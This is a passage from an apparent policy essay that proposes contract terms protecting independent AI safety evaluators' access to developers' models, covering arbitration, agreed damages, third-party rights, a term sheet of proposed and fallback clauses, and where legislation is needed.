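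If either side rejects the expert's decision, expedited arbitration is usually the best next step. An arbitrator can hear secret evidence privately and may have more freedom than a judge in choosing a remedy. In *Advanced Micro Devices v. Intel* (1994), the California Supreme Court upheld an arbitrator's award of a free license to Intel technology. It held that arbitrators may choose a remedy that a court could not, as long as the remedy is rationally related to the contract and its breach. That arbitration took more than four years, so an evaluator should ask for an interim ruling within 15 days, the usual limit for emergency arbitrators under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, and a final ruling within 60.

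Agreed damages save the evaluator from having to prove every loss. In the invented case, the contract could require $1,500 for each missing day of notice, the researchers' combined daily pay. If the developer owed 90 days and gave seven, it would pay

(90 − 7) × $1,500 = $124,500.

California courts generally enforce such a figure between businesses if it was reasonable when they signed. English courts refuse to enforce one that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. This amount is close to the actual loss, so it should pass both tests. The agreement must also exempt the payment from any cap on liability.

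The same clause could require a developer that withdraws access without cause to pay for equipment the evaluator cannot reuse. This would cover the $40,000 that the nonprofit would still lose even with 90 days' notice. The developer might fairly ask for the payment to shrink over the year as the equipment gets used. If access ended after eight of the twelve months, the developer would then owe a third, or about $13,300.

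These sums are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which might willingly pay them to get rid of a critic. An evaluator who needs the access itself should ask for court-ordered performance. The contract can say that money would not be an adequate remedy, which a court may consider but need not accept. A court is more likely to order performance if the duty is easy to supervise, such as two weeks of access to a named checkpoint. In California, an agreed sum does not by itself prevent a court from ordering performance.

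The contract could also give rights to a third party. For example, it could name a second evaluator that the developer must admit within 30 days of removing the first, and let that evaluator enforce the promise. English law allows this under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, and American courts also let third parties enforce contracts clearly meant to benefit them. The developer would have to vet a team it may never need, but it could not end outside scrutiny by dismissing one evaluator.

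The cheapest remedy is to require the developer to disclose that access ended. Within four business days, the developer would announce the date, who made the decision and the general reason. The evaluator could publish a reply. The deadline comes from the American rule for listed companies that change their financial auditors. A short delay would be reasonable if the announcement would reveal an unfixed vulnerability. Otherwise the only harm to the developer would be embarrassment, which may discourage an unfair withdrawal more than a payment of $124,500 would.

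### A one-page term sheet

The periods and amounts in this term sheet are proposals. For each term, the last column gives a weaker version that an evaluator might accept if the developer refuses the original.

| Clause | Proposed term | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Overrides the developer's online terms; both sides sign | Overrides them on notice, suspension and liability |
| Models | Current model and stronger successors, 20 business days before release | Written reasons for leaving out a successor |
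| Depth | Listed systems, data and staff; answers to new requests in 3 business days | Answers in 10 business days |
| Duration | 12 months, renewing unless a side objects 90 days before the end | Fixed pilot with no withdrawal except for cause |
| Model changes | One version for each test; 10 business days' notice of planned changes | Same-day notice of every change |
| Withdrawal without cause | 90 days' notice | 30 days on site, then 60 days of remote access |
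| Termination for cause | Listed grounds, 30 days to correct a breach, no retaliation | Listed grounds and written reasons |
| Emergency suspension | Affected test only; reasons in 2 business days, review in 7 days, end after 14 unless danger remains | Review every 14 days |
| Government order | Stop only what a binding order covers; restore access within 5 business days of its end | Restore access as soon as practical |
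| Work under way | Finish current tests; independent custodian keeps notes | Export results and notes after a security check |
| Old versions | Keep weights and settings for 3 years; rerun disputed tests | Developer reruns tests while the evaluator watches |
| Publication | Evaluator controls the text; 10 business days for listed redactions | Evaluator may always describe limits on its access |
| Safe harbor | No lawsuit or automatic suspension for agreed tests | Written approval before each risky test |
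| Funding and independence | A year's money paid in advance; ties over the past 48 months disclosed | Guaranteed computing power; current ties and job talks disclosed |
| Disputes | Expert decision in 10 business days; interim arbitration ruling in 15 days, final ruling in 60 | Arbitration with a fixed deadline |
| Remedies | $1,500 for each missing day of notice, plus lost equipment costs; court-ordered access; rights for a second evaluator; public announcement within 4 business days | Public announcement |

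An evaluator that can get only a few of these terms should start with a fixed access period that the developer cannot end without cause, and the right to describe the limits on its access. The fixed period lets it plan its work, and the right to describe limits lets it at least warn readers if the developer makes the work impossible.

### Terms that need legislation

A developer can refuse to sign any of these terms, and it may find another evaluator who asks for less. Contracts can still deal with many everyday problems, such as sudden model changes or lost notes, because the solutions take fairly few resources and the developer also benefits from reliable tests. But a law is needed to make developers admit outside evaluators at all, since a company that wants no scrutiny has no reason to agree to it.

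The law would also have to specify who chooses and removes evaluators. A ban on retaliation can protect a critic for the length of a contract, but the developer can normally choose someone else afterward. Bak-Coleman similarly says that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence current work. Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An agency that assigned evaluators, or had to approve their removal, would take much of this power away from the developer.

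Voluntary funding has the same weakness. A developer can stop contributing to a shared fund after a bad year or a critical report, and its competitors can benefit from the evaluators' work without paying. A compulsory fee on all large developers would prevent both, though someone independent would still have to distribute the money fairly.

An agreement can't bind people who never signed it, so only legislation can shield good-faith testers from criminal liability or limit claims by outsiders. Legislation could also extend whistleblower protection to embedded evaluators, whom the Illinois law leaves out. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have a way to report the most serious unresolved dangers to a government body, but acknowledge that this may be hard to arrange while developers can decline to take part. A statute could name that body and require it to respond.
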